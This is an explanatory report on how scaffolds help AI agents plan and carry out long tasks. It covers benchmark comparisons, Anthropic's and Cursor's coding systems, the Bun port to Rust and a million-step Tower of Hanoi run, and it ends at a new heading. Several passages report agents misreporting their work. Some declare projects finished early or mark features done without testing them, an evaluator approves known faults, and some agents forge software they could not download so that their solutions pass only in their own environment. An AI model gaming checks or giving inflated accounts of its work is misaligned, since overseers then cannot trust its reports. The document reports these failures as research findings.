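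The same reasoning may explain why agents sometimes finish work far beyond their measured horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that in early 2026 wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a very large game to run on a different system. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, while the best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected. A compiler has a language standard to follow and many existing programs to test it on, so an agent can find and correct its mistakes early.

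METR's researchers have acknowledged that their original tasks lack several things that make real work harder. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes their list: a program can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. The last two matter most for planning, because an agent can use trial and error instead of planning ahead if mistakes carry no penalty and resources never run out.

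METR has since tested models on a limited budget, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two, through 82 successive improvements. METR started six models from the March 2026 record and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. An agent that spends money on a bad idea has less left for better ones, so its early choices limit its later ones.

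The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People need roughly 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at METR's assumed wage, so $10,000 of their work would buy about 4%. METR also calculated an *expenditure horizon* for each model, the budget at which a person and the model achieve equal gains. The highest was $3,300, and that model was better value than people only on smaller budgets.

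Two of the contest's most active participants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so much of the skill lies in choosing what to try next and when to give up on it. The maintainer of the contest thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, though many were not very original. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

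Mistakes in the speedrun are still easy to undo. An agent can measure the effect of an idea within minutes and go back to the previous record if the idea fails, so a bad choice costs only money. A research group that spends a year collecting the wrong data cannot get that year back, and it may not discover the mistake until the end.

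## How do scaffolds divide a long task and keep it on course?

A scaffold gives the model one manageable piece of a long task at a time, keeps the plan and the finished work outside the model, and checks each piece before starting the next. Systems built this way have written million-line programs. They work best when someone already knows how to divide the task and test the parts.

### From a simple loop to separate roles

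In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven programming scaffolds and describe seven parts: a loop that calls the model, a connection to the model's provider, tools, memory management, safety controls, a way to run several agents, and a way for users to add features. The smallest system, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 43 tools.

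Suppose a village hall wants a website where local groups can book its two rooms. The simplest scaffold for building it would use the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command that runs the program. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. The model can then respond to error messages that it could not have planned for. According to Barbaste and colleagues, most current agents still rely on this loop.

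An agent that only reacts to the last result can lose track of the goal. When building a room-booking app, for example, it might spend hours improving the booking form and never stop two groups from booking the same room. A scaffold can therefore have the model make a plan before carrying it out. When Anthropic gave one of its coding agents a short request without a planning stage, the agent started building at once and produced an app with fewer features than it did with planning.

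Plans can also make an agent perform worse. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues found that plans written by GPT-4o lowered a small Qwen model's success rate on simulated household tasks from 72% to 56%, although they raised its score on simulated science experiments from 31% to 42%. Tan and colleagues think that many plans are too detailed for easy tasks and too vague for hard ones. They had GPT-4o write plans at three levels of detail, then tested versions of each plan that included one, two or all three levels. They used the shortest of the best-performing versions to train a planner that chooses the level of detail itself.

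*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a task only after an agent has tried and failed to complete it. A planner then divides the task into a few smaller ones, and each of these gets the same treatment, up to a fixed depth. The model in effect writes the methods that an expert would have to supply for an HTN planner. The drawbacks are that every split requires a failed attempt first and that the agent has to recognise that it has failed.

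Agents are poor judges of their own work. Anthropic found that they confidently praised results that a person would call mediocre. It was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent criticise its own work, though the evaluator was also too generous at first.

Separate roles also save space in the context window. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, argues in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that a single agent on a long job must keep track of both the overall goal and the details of the current step, and does one of them badly. If a planner leaves all the coding to workers, its context stays free of details, and each worker can use all of its own context for one small task. Lin suspects that this matters more than the time saved by working in parallel, but Cursor has not tested the two effects separately.

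### Memory outside the model

A model's performance can decline well before its context window is full. Anthropic calls this "context rot" and says that the more tokens the window contains, the less accurately the model recalls them. Scaffolds therefore keep the plan and a record of progress in files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the agents on a long project to engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Each new agent reads the files to learn what has been done and what to do next.

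These files can become too long themselves. kiankyars (2026), a programmer who ran several coding agents in parallel, reported that the project's notes became enormous. Cursor told its agents to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, and later limited the number of lines in a guide that all its agents share.

If an agent fills its context in the middle of a task, the scaffold can summarise the older part of the conversation and let the same agent continue, which engineers call *compaction*. It can also start a new agent with an empty context and a handoff note. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish when it seemed to think its context was running out. Compaction did not fully solve this, but a fresh start did. A fresh start also removes the old mistakes that, in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, led some models to make new ones, but the new agent then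 depends entirely on the handoff note.

Any summary may leave out something that turns out to matter. To limit this risk, the scaffold described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* records every event in a permanent log outside the context window, and the agent can go back and read any part of it. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

### Tests, checkpoints and rollback

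Even with good notes, a scaffold needs feedback to detect drift and recover from errors. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues point out that choosing the right context improves what goes into each step but does neither of these things. A scaffold can get feedback by running tests itself, so that a task counts as finished only if the program works, regardless of what the agent reports.

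Before each task, the scaffold can also save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the project that it can restore later. Programmers usually do this with Git, a program that records successive versions of files. Restoring a checkpoint, called *rollback*, keeps a failed attempt from making the next one harder. It cannot undo effects outside the project, such as an email sent to every group that uses the hall.

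The following pseudocode combines all these parts:

```
build(goal):
    plan = planner(goal)                  # subgoals, each with tests
    while plan has an unfinished subgoal:
        result = solve(next unfinished subgoal, depth = 0)
        if result is "done": mark the subgoal finished
        else:
            plan = planner(goal, plan, result)    # change a subgoal
            restore the code from before that subgoal
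            mark that subgoal and all later ones unfinished

solve(task, depth):
    save a checkpoint
    report = worker(task)
    fault = check(task)
    if there is no fault: save the code; return "done"
    restore the checkpoint
    add report and fault to the notes
    if planner blames an earlier subgoal, or depth = 2: return fault
    for part in planner(task, fault):     # split only after a failure
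        result = solve(part, depth + 1)
        if result is not "done": return result
    return "done" if check(task) finds no fault, otherwise the fault

worker(task):
    context = task + plan + notes         # a fresh start
    repeat until the model reports that it is finished or stuck:
        action = model(context)
        context = context + action + result of running the action
        if context is nearly full: summarise the oldest part
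    return the model's report

check(task):
    run the tests; ask a reviewer about the changed code
    return any fault
```

The plan and the notes stay outside the code, so a rollback doesn't erase them. Otherwise the next worker could repeat the mistake that caused the rollback.

### The village hall's website

The planner divides the work on the website into four subgoals: store the bookings, let groups book a free room, add weekly bookings, and show a calendar. Under the first subgoal, it specifies that the program should store every time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), a common choice in programming. UTC matches British time in winter but is an hour behind it in summer.

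The first worker writes the storage code, and the tests pass. The second tries to build the whole booking page at once, and a test shows that two groups can still book the same room for the same evening. The scaffold restores the checkpoint. The planner then splits the task into the rule against double bookings and the page itself, and two new workers complete them.

The weekly bookings reveal a mistake in the plan. One test books a choir for 7 pm every Thursday from January and checks the times through to June. From April onwards, the program shows 8 pm. The worker fixes this by subtracting an hour from every booking after 1 April. The test now passes, but the reviewer objects that the clocks change on a different date each year.

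Splitting the task further would not help, because the fault lies in how the program stores times. The planner detects this, so `solve` returns the fault to `build`. The planner then changes the first subgoal so that the program stores the local time and the name of the time zone. The scaffold restores the checkpoint from before that subgoal, and new workers rebuild the storage and the booking page. The weekly bookings then work all year round.

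This repair depended on a test that continued past the end of March. If the test had covered only January to March, the choir would probably have been the first to find the error. The planner also had to identify the real cause, which the agents in Wang, Wen and colleagues' failed runs seldom did. The rollback took little work because the site was not yet in use. If it had already held real bookings, the planner would have had to convert them to the new format.

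### Anthropic's scaffold for long coding runs

Anthropic's 2025 scaffold uses two kinds of agent. An initialiser turns a request into a list of features and creates a progress file, a Git repository and a script that starts the program. Coding agents then work on one feature at a time, over as many sessions as the project needs. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) reports that Anthropic's team stored the list in a structured data format because the models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text.

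Anthropic chose this design because it had seen agents fail in several ways. Agents tried to build the whole app at once, ran out of context and left half-finished features without explanation. Later agents saw that much of the work was done and declared the project complete. Some also marked features as finished without testing them as a user would.

In 2026, Anthropic described a three-agent scaffold. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the features one at a time, and an evaluator clicks through the running app to look for faults. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what to build and how to test it. The planner avoids technical details because a mistake there would affect everything built on it.

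Asked to create a program for making simple video games, the planner specified 16 features in ten stages. The evaluator checked 27 criteria in the third stage alone. The resulting game was playable, unlike the one a single agent produced. But the player's character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. A later, simpler version of the scaffold built a music editor in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator reported several gaps, including a record button that did not record anything.

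Nobody intervened during these runs, but an engineer had to prepare the evaluator. In early runs, it found real faults and then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. It still missed bugs in parts of the app that it had not explored thoroughly. InfoQ (2026) also notes that people still have to calibrate such a system and check its quality. The published evidence consists of a few projects that Anthropic chose and judged itself.

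### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor first gave many agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents locked the file to prevent conflicts and then failed to unlock it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

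Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that the next attempts had different faults. A planner that wrote the whole plan in advance could not react to new problems, and all the agents had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then let one agent plan, assign work, review code and merge the results. With so many duties, it sometimes stopped assigning work, did tasks itself or declared the project finished too early.

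In the design Cursor settled on, a main planner is responsible for the whole goal and can pass parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers take individual tasks and edit their own copies of the code. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report of what it did and any problems or doubts. The report gives the planner a reason to revise the plan.

Cursor used this system to build a web browser from scratch. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that the system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, with about 2,000 agents at its peak. The agents needed no help during the run, but people rewrote the agents' instructions between runs.

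The browser was far from finished. In a post that Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) quotes, Willison found that it garbled the name of a tab and displayed a huge plus sign next to Google's search button. More seriously, the first version, which could not run JavaScript, had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the original specification. The agents had faithfully followed a bad high-level decision, and no local test could have exposed the mistake.

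Cursor also accepted a small, steady rate of errors. When it required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could hold up the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once. Work went faster when Cursor let errors through and other agents repaired them soon afterwards. This works only if repairs keep pace with new errors and someone checks the final version.

By July 2026, Cursor had a new version of the system and tested it by having agents recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet. Lin reports that all four combinations of models eventually passed the entire test suite, which the agents had not seen. The cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565.

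Many of the changes deal with subgoals that were not really independent. In the old system, two planners could unknowingly build the same component in different ways, and one run ended up with three separate SQL packages. Planners must now make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the plan settle the same question. They record the decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision references the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two planners contradict each other, another agent merges their documents.

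The new system also uses several reviewers that see different information. One may see everything the worker did, and another only the finished code. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If they overlook the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. Lin suspects these reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, although Cursor didn't measure their effect separately.

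In this system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still got caught in runaway activity, so Cursor used an older model for the comparison. People checked the code after each run for cheating and shortcuts, but Cursor says it has not yet analysed the published version in depth. Passing the tests shows that the database answers those queries correctly, but not that it is as fast or reliable as SQLite.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

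*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and most of the translation took place over 11 days in May. Zig programmers have to manage memory by hand, and Bun's developers kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in memory management. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

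Sumner, who created Bun, made the main decisions. He wanted to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the original, leaving improvements for later. He spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and the model recorded the results in a guide. Other agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of memory. Sumner tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

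One agent translated each file, at least two others reviewed it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code gave another part of the program a piece of memory to release later, but also released it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but would have released the same memory twice.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and some used Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions for the process rather than correcting the code by hand.

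According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. None of the code compiled at first, and the agents took about 12 more hours to fix roughly 1,600 compiler errors. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the total cost at about $165,000. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

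Sumner writes that Claude Code has run on the new program since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found good evidence that it contained the new program. However, Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used. The Rust code still resembles the original Zig, and it contains sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not guarantee that the program handles memory correctly. The developers plan to reduce these gradually.

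Of the three projects, Bun required the least planning from the agents. Each Zig file in the original program became one task, and the existing code determined what each part had to do. The program's tests were written in another language, so they worked on the new version without changes. Anthropic's and Cursor's agents had to find their own subgoals, and one of those two projects had the clearest planning failure in the three accounts, the browser's architecture.

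### A million steps without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi can be divided completely into steps before any agent starts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Their system made all 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves of the solution correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers.

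A single agent would have almost no chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. If it made one mistake in every 500 moves on average, its chance would be 0.998^1,048,575, or about 10^−912. Even a 50% chance would require fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new agent with an empty context. The agent received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The scaffold sampled answers to the same prompt until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

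Suppose each vote is correct with probability *p*, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* ahead. If every correct vote became a wrong one and vice versa, the wrong answer would win by *k* instead. The reversed series has *k* more wrong votes than correct ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. The same ratio holds for every such series, so the chance of choosing the wrong move is

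1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

The table shows what this means for a model that gets 99.8% of single moves right.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | about 10^−912 |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. At this accuracy, that takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average, or about 3.2 million in total. Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about 500 times less likely, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

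These figures depend on the votes being independent and usually correct. If the model chose correctly only 40% of the time in some position, and its wrong answers agreed, voting until one answer led by three would select the correct move 23% of the time. That is worse than taking a single vote, and one such position could make the whole run fail.

The method also needs someone to divide the task beforehand. The agents followed a rule of moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction on every other move, and in between making the only legal move that does not involve it. This rule solves the whole planning problem, leaving a million small steps, each with one correct answer that depends only on the current position and the previous move. The experiment shows that a scaffold can make execution extremely reliable, but the model never had to find a plan.

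Most projects don't come with such a rule. Two agents may write different programs that are both correct, so a scaffold cannot simply count matching answers. Some decisions are also too large to split into easy questions, and the agents may share a misconception about them. If the village hall's scaffold asked a hundred agents how to store the time of a booking, most might well choose UTC. Voting would then select an option that moves the choir's rehearsals to 8 pm in April, after the clocks go forward.

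## How much do scaffolds add, and does the gain last as models improve?

Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model has moved test scores by between about one percentage point and more than 50. The gains tend to be large when a task is hard but possible for the model, and when the scaffold supplies something the model lacks. Elaborate scaffolds now add little to the strongest models' performance on familiar programming tasks. Training can teach a model many of the habits a scaffold imposes, but the model still needs outside software to store its work and test it independently.

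### Large effects on GAIA, small ones on SWE-Bench Pro

GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave 139 of them to five models, with three attempts under each of three scaffolds. One was the plain ReAct loop, and another had the model write a plan and then start afresh to carry it out. The most elaborate divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress.

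On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point difference excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The fault occurred when an agent fetched a web page, so the crashed attempts may have involved harder questions than the rest. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

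Planning may not explain all of the gain. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two raised Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, as one would expect if the tools produced much of the gain. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, so a scaffold that required a written plan added planning that these models can normally do on their own.

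Stronger models did not consistently depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus, the most capable of the three. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A comparison on programming tasks seems to contradict these results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on 642 tasks from real software projects, using the one-tool mini-swe-agent and two richer scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

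The 0.3% figure understates how much scaffolds matter, because the models solved nearly all the tasks and left little variance to explain. The choice of model explained less than 3% by the same measure, though few people doubt that models matter. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, failed 8.4% of the tasks with OpenCode and 15.9% with Pi.

The scaffold also affected token use, though not for every model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, although its success rates were within 1.5 points of each other. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with every scaffold.

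### Has the spread narrowed?

SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 programming problems, has results for several generations of models. Guo and colleagues collected public scores from the benchmark. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

This is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears. The lowest Sonnet result dates from June 2024 and may come from an earlier version of the model. Without it, the Sonnet scores span 4.6 points. The Opus range combines two models, and the two Opus 4.5 results with public scaffolds are 76.8% and 77.6%. The runs also used different reasoning settings.

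SWE-bench Verified has serious flaws. Dan and colleagues note that leading systems saturated it and that its older problems may have appeared in training data. Epoch AI rates it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests could narrow the spread in scores among strong systems, because a better scaffold cannot help an agent pass a test that rejects correct solutions.

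Even so, the two Opus 4.5 results suggest that a strong model needs little scaffolding for this kind of task. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-swe-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a much larger system with file editing and web browsing.

Newer models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent completes tasks at a command line, still vary widely with the scaffold. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 76.4% with Meta-Harness, which searches automatically for a good scaffold design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 59.4% with Google's own scaffold and 80.2% with another. Among 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median spread was 13.6 points.

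These are leaderboard entries, not controlled experiments. The teams could tune their scaffolds to the test, and the gap between the best and worst of many entries exaggerates what a typical change would achieve. Some scaffolds also use far more computation. With Meta-Harness, Opus read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 79,400 for Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, which scored 62.9%.

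A better model can add more than a better scaffold. With the same scaffold, Terminus 2, the score rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 54.0% for GPT-5.2 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Switching GPT-5.3-Codex from Terminus 2 to its best scaffold added another 13.7 points.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard scaffold, which does not favour any company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter scaffold, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

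Better context management could plausibly have helped this much, because an agent in an interactive environment has to remember what its earlier actions revealed. But the two scores alone do not show which feature made the difference. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, but the 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's supporting software.

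The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), overstates the scaffold's role. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% accounts for most of the gain since then.

### When extra memory does not help

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested a different kind of memory, a scratchpad for notes, on ten open models. Each model worked in an ordinary ReAct loop and in a version with the scratchpad, where the scaffold inserted all the notes into the prompt at every step. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, no model completed a larger share of the work on average with the scratchpad. Kimi K2.5's average fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small 3.2's fell from 0.71 to 0.58.

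Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse with this external memory design and four as unaffected, but they label a drop of 0.03 "neutral" for DeepSeek V3 and harmful for two other models. Four models' scores fell by 0.06 or more, which is enough to cast doubt on this design but not on external memory in general.

The experiment's limits probably contributed, since each run could use at most 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens. Writing a note took a step, and repeating 1,000 tokens of notes over 50 steps would use 50,000 tokens if the limit applied to all steps combined. The earlier conversation also stayed in the prompt, so many notes would have duplicated text the model could already see. In Anthropic's and Cursor's long programming projects, agents used notes to learn about earlier work they had not seen.

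An extra planning stage can also lower performance. With the scaffold that separated planning from execution, Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier GAIA questions, about 23 percentage points lower than with its best scaffold.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The same improvement looks larger in percentage points when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. A fairer measure is the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A scaffold that doubles the odds raises a 50% success rate to 67%, but a 95% rate only to 97.4% and a 5% rate only to 9.5%. The table gives the ratio of each model's highest odds to its lowest.

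| Test | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 28 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 2.3 |
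| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 | 2.8 |

By this measure, Inkling's 7.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2 are almost as large an effect as Opus 4.6's 18.4 points on Terminal-Bench. The ratios are still uncertain, especially for scores near 100%, where a few tasks can change the ratio.

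In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^β, where *h* is the 50% time horizon. A scaffold that multiplies the odds by *k* on every task therefore multiplies *h* by *k*^(1/β). If β is 1, doubling the odds doubles the horizon, which equals about 3.6 months of progress at the rate in recent press reports. Starace notes that METR treats its published horizons as lower bounds because better scaffolds might raise them.

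The remaining differences depend on whether the scaffold supplies something the model lacks. The clearest evidence comes from small models that run on a personal computer. Wang and Huang (2026) compared their own scaffold, Mingbird, with three others on four open models of 2 to 35 billion parameters. Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, Mingbird scored 0.821 and its strongest competitor scored 0.271.

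Most of the failures with the other scaffolds were tasks that the model never really attempted or gave up on. When the smallest model used those scaffolds, 53 of 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90. Mingbird runs checks on the files and rejects a claim that the work is finished if the checks fail. When Wang and Huang switched off five of its six interventions at this stage, the score on new tasks fell by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the task text did not close the gap.

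Mingbird's overall lead probably overstates its advantage, because Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the main test, and the competing scaffolds were built for much larger models. The experiment with the checks is more informative because only the checks changed. It suggests that telling these models the rule was not enough, and that something outside them had to enforce it.

### What a model can learn from its scaffold

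A scaffold might be temporary if the model could learn to do what the scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, some models cannot learn to do this. Its example is a route-finding problem, like working out whether a driver can get from one junction to another through one-way streets.

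Suppose the town has *N* junctions. The scaffold keeps a list of those it has reached and queries the model only about whether a street leads directly from one junction to another, which takes a single lookup. It adds each new junction to the list and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of new junctions. This *breadth-first search* takes at most *N*² queries and memory proportional to *N*.

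Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole map. Gai and colleagues consider transformers with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input length *n*. Each may write a chain of thought of about *c* log₂ *n* tokens, where *c* is a constant. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe, no such model can answer correctly for every map. NL is the class of problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory if it is allowed to guess correctly. TC⁰ is the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count how many of their inputs are on.

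The proof has three steps:

1. Earlier work shows that circuits of the TC⁰ type can reproduce the calculation of a transformer like this.
2. A short chain of thought does not take the model beyond TC⁰. If each token is one of *a* possibilities, there are about *a*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *a*) possible chains. This number is polynomial in *n*, so a circuit can check all the chains in parallel.
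3. Every problem in NL can be converted into a route-finding problem. A model that always solved route-finding would therefore place all of NL inside TC⁰, contradicting the assumption.

The theorem assumes a very short chain of thought. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ *n* is about 20, while current reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens. With enough room, a model could list the junctions it has reached and carry out the search itself, which the theorem does not rule out.

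The theorem also applies to models much larger than the one inside the scaffold, provided that they have a fixed number of layers and that the maps can grow without limit. It has little bearing on maps of a fixed size, which a large enough model might handle without a scaffold. This matters for Gai and colleagues' experiments, which used problems of limited size.

In one experiment, a small transformer and a search program together solved 99% of simple Sokoban puzzles. Gai and colleagues then trained models to write out the whole search without the program. Models of the original size solved far fewer puzzles than the combined system, even with more examples and longer training. As the models grew, the gap fell from 65 points to 13. With a different scaffold, which backtracked when a move looked unpromising, the largest models overtook the combined system.

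Longer reasoning also helped. On 20-step arithmetic problems, models that learned to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well without the scaffold as with it.

Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern with the language model Qwen3-1.7B, which originally scored about 31% on competition mathematics. With a scaffold that generated many solutions and repeatedly combined them, it reached 43.6% using 85 model calls. After training on records of the scaffold's work, the same model levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way did better than the smaller model with its scaffold.

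These results suggest that a larger model can sometimes learn to do what a scaffold did for a smaller one, which partly supports the claim that scaffolds are temporary. They leave open whether training could close the gap at the same model size, because all the trained models learned by imitating written records and the Qwen model had its thinking mode switched off. Reinforcement learning with a long chain of thought could give a different result.

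### Are scaffolds temporary?

If models learn in training to do what scaffolds do for them, a given scaffold should add less to each new generation of models. The small difference between simple and elaborate scaffolds for Opus 4.5 fits this prediction, as do the shrinking spreads on the easier GAIA questions. A test by Gai and colleagues on QED-Nano, a small model already trained intensively on mathematical proofs, also fits. Scaffolds that made at most seven calls gave it no clear gain. Only a much larger scaffold, designed to make 40 calls, gave a clear gain.

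Results on the harder GAIA questions, Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 do not fit the prediction, since changing the scaffold still greatly improved recent models' performance. One explanation is that scaffolds become unnecessary for some tasks while people start using scaffolds for harder ones. A repair procedure that helped a 2024 model fix a single bug may not help a 2026 model, but the newer model may need a scaffold to build a whole program.

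Models can learn to do some parts of a scaffold's job more easily than others. Training can teach a model to plan first, or to check its work before it stops. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three of their models. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to teach models some of this behaviour. They also think that many failures come from what the scaffold shows the model or when the scaffold runs a check, and that changing the model alone cannot fix all of these.

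Other parts of a scaffold do jobs that must happen outside the model. Training cannot teach a model the result of a test that nobody has run, and the model needs storage to keep its work after its context is gone. A check is also much less useful if the agent can tamper with it. In tests by Dan and colleagues, some agents without internet access forged a piece of software that they needed but could not download. Their solutions passed in the environment where the agents had worked, but failed when the researchers tested them in a clean copy.

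## What kinds of training make models plan better?

Training has raised small models' success on some multi-step tasks from under 15% to over 95%, although part of that gain probably comes from learning how a particular test works. Researchers have tried four main approaches: having a model imitate example plans, rewarding correct answers to reasoning problems, rewarding completed agent tasks, and rewarding subgoals and actions separately. The last approach did best in the published comparisons on agent tasks, but those comparisons used models of at most 8 billion parameters and fairly short tasks.

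### Imitating example plans

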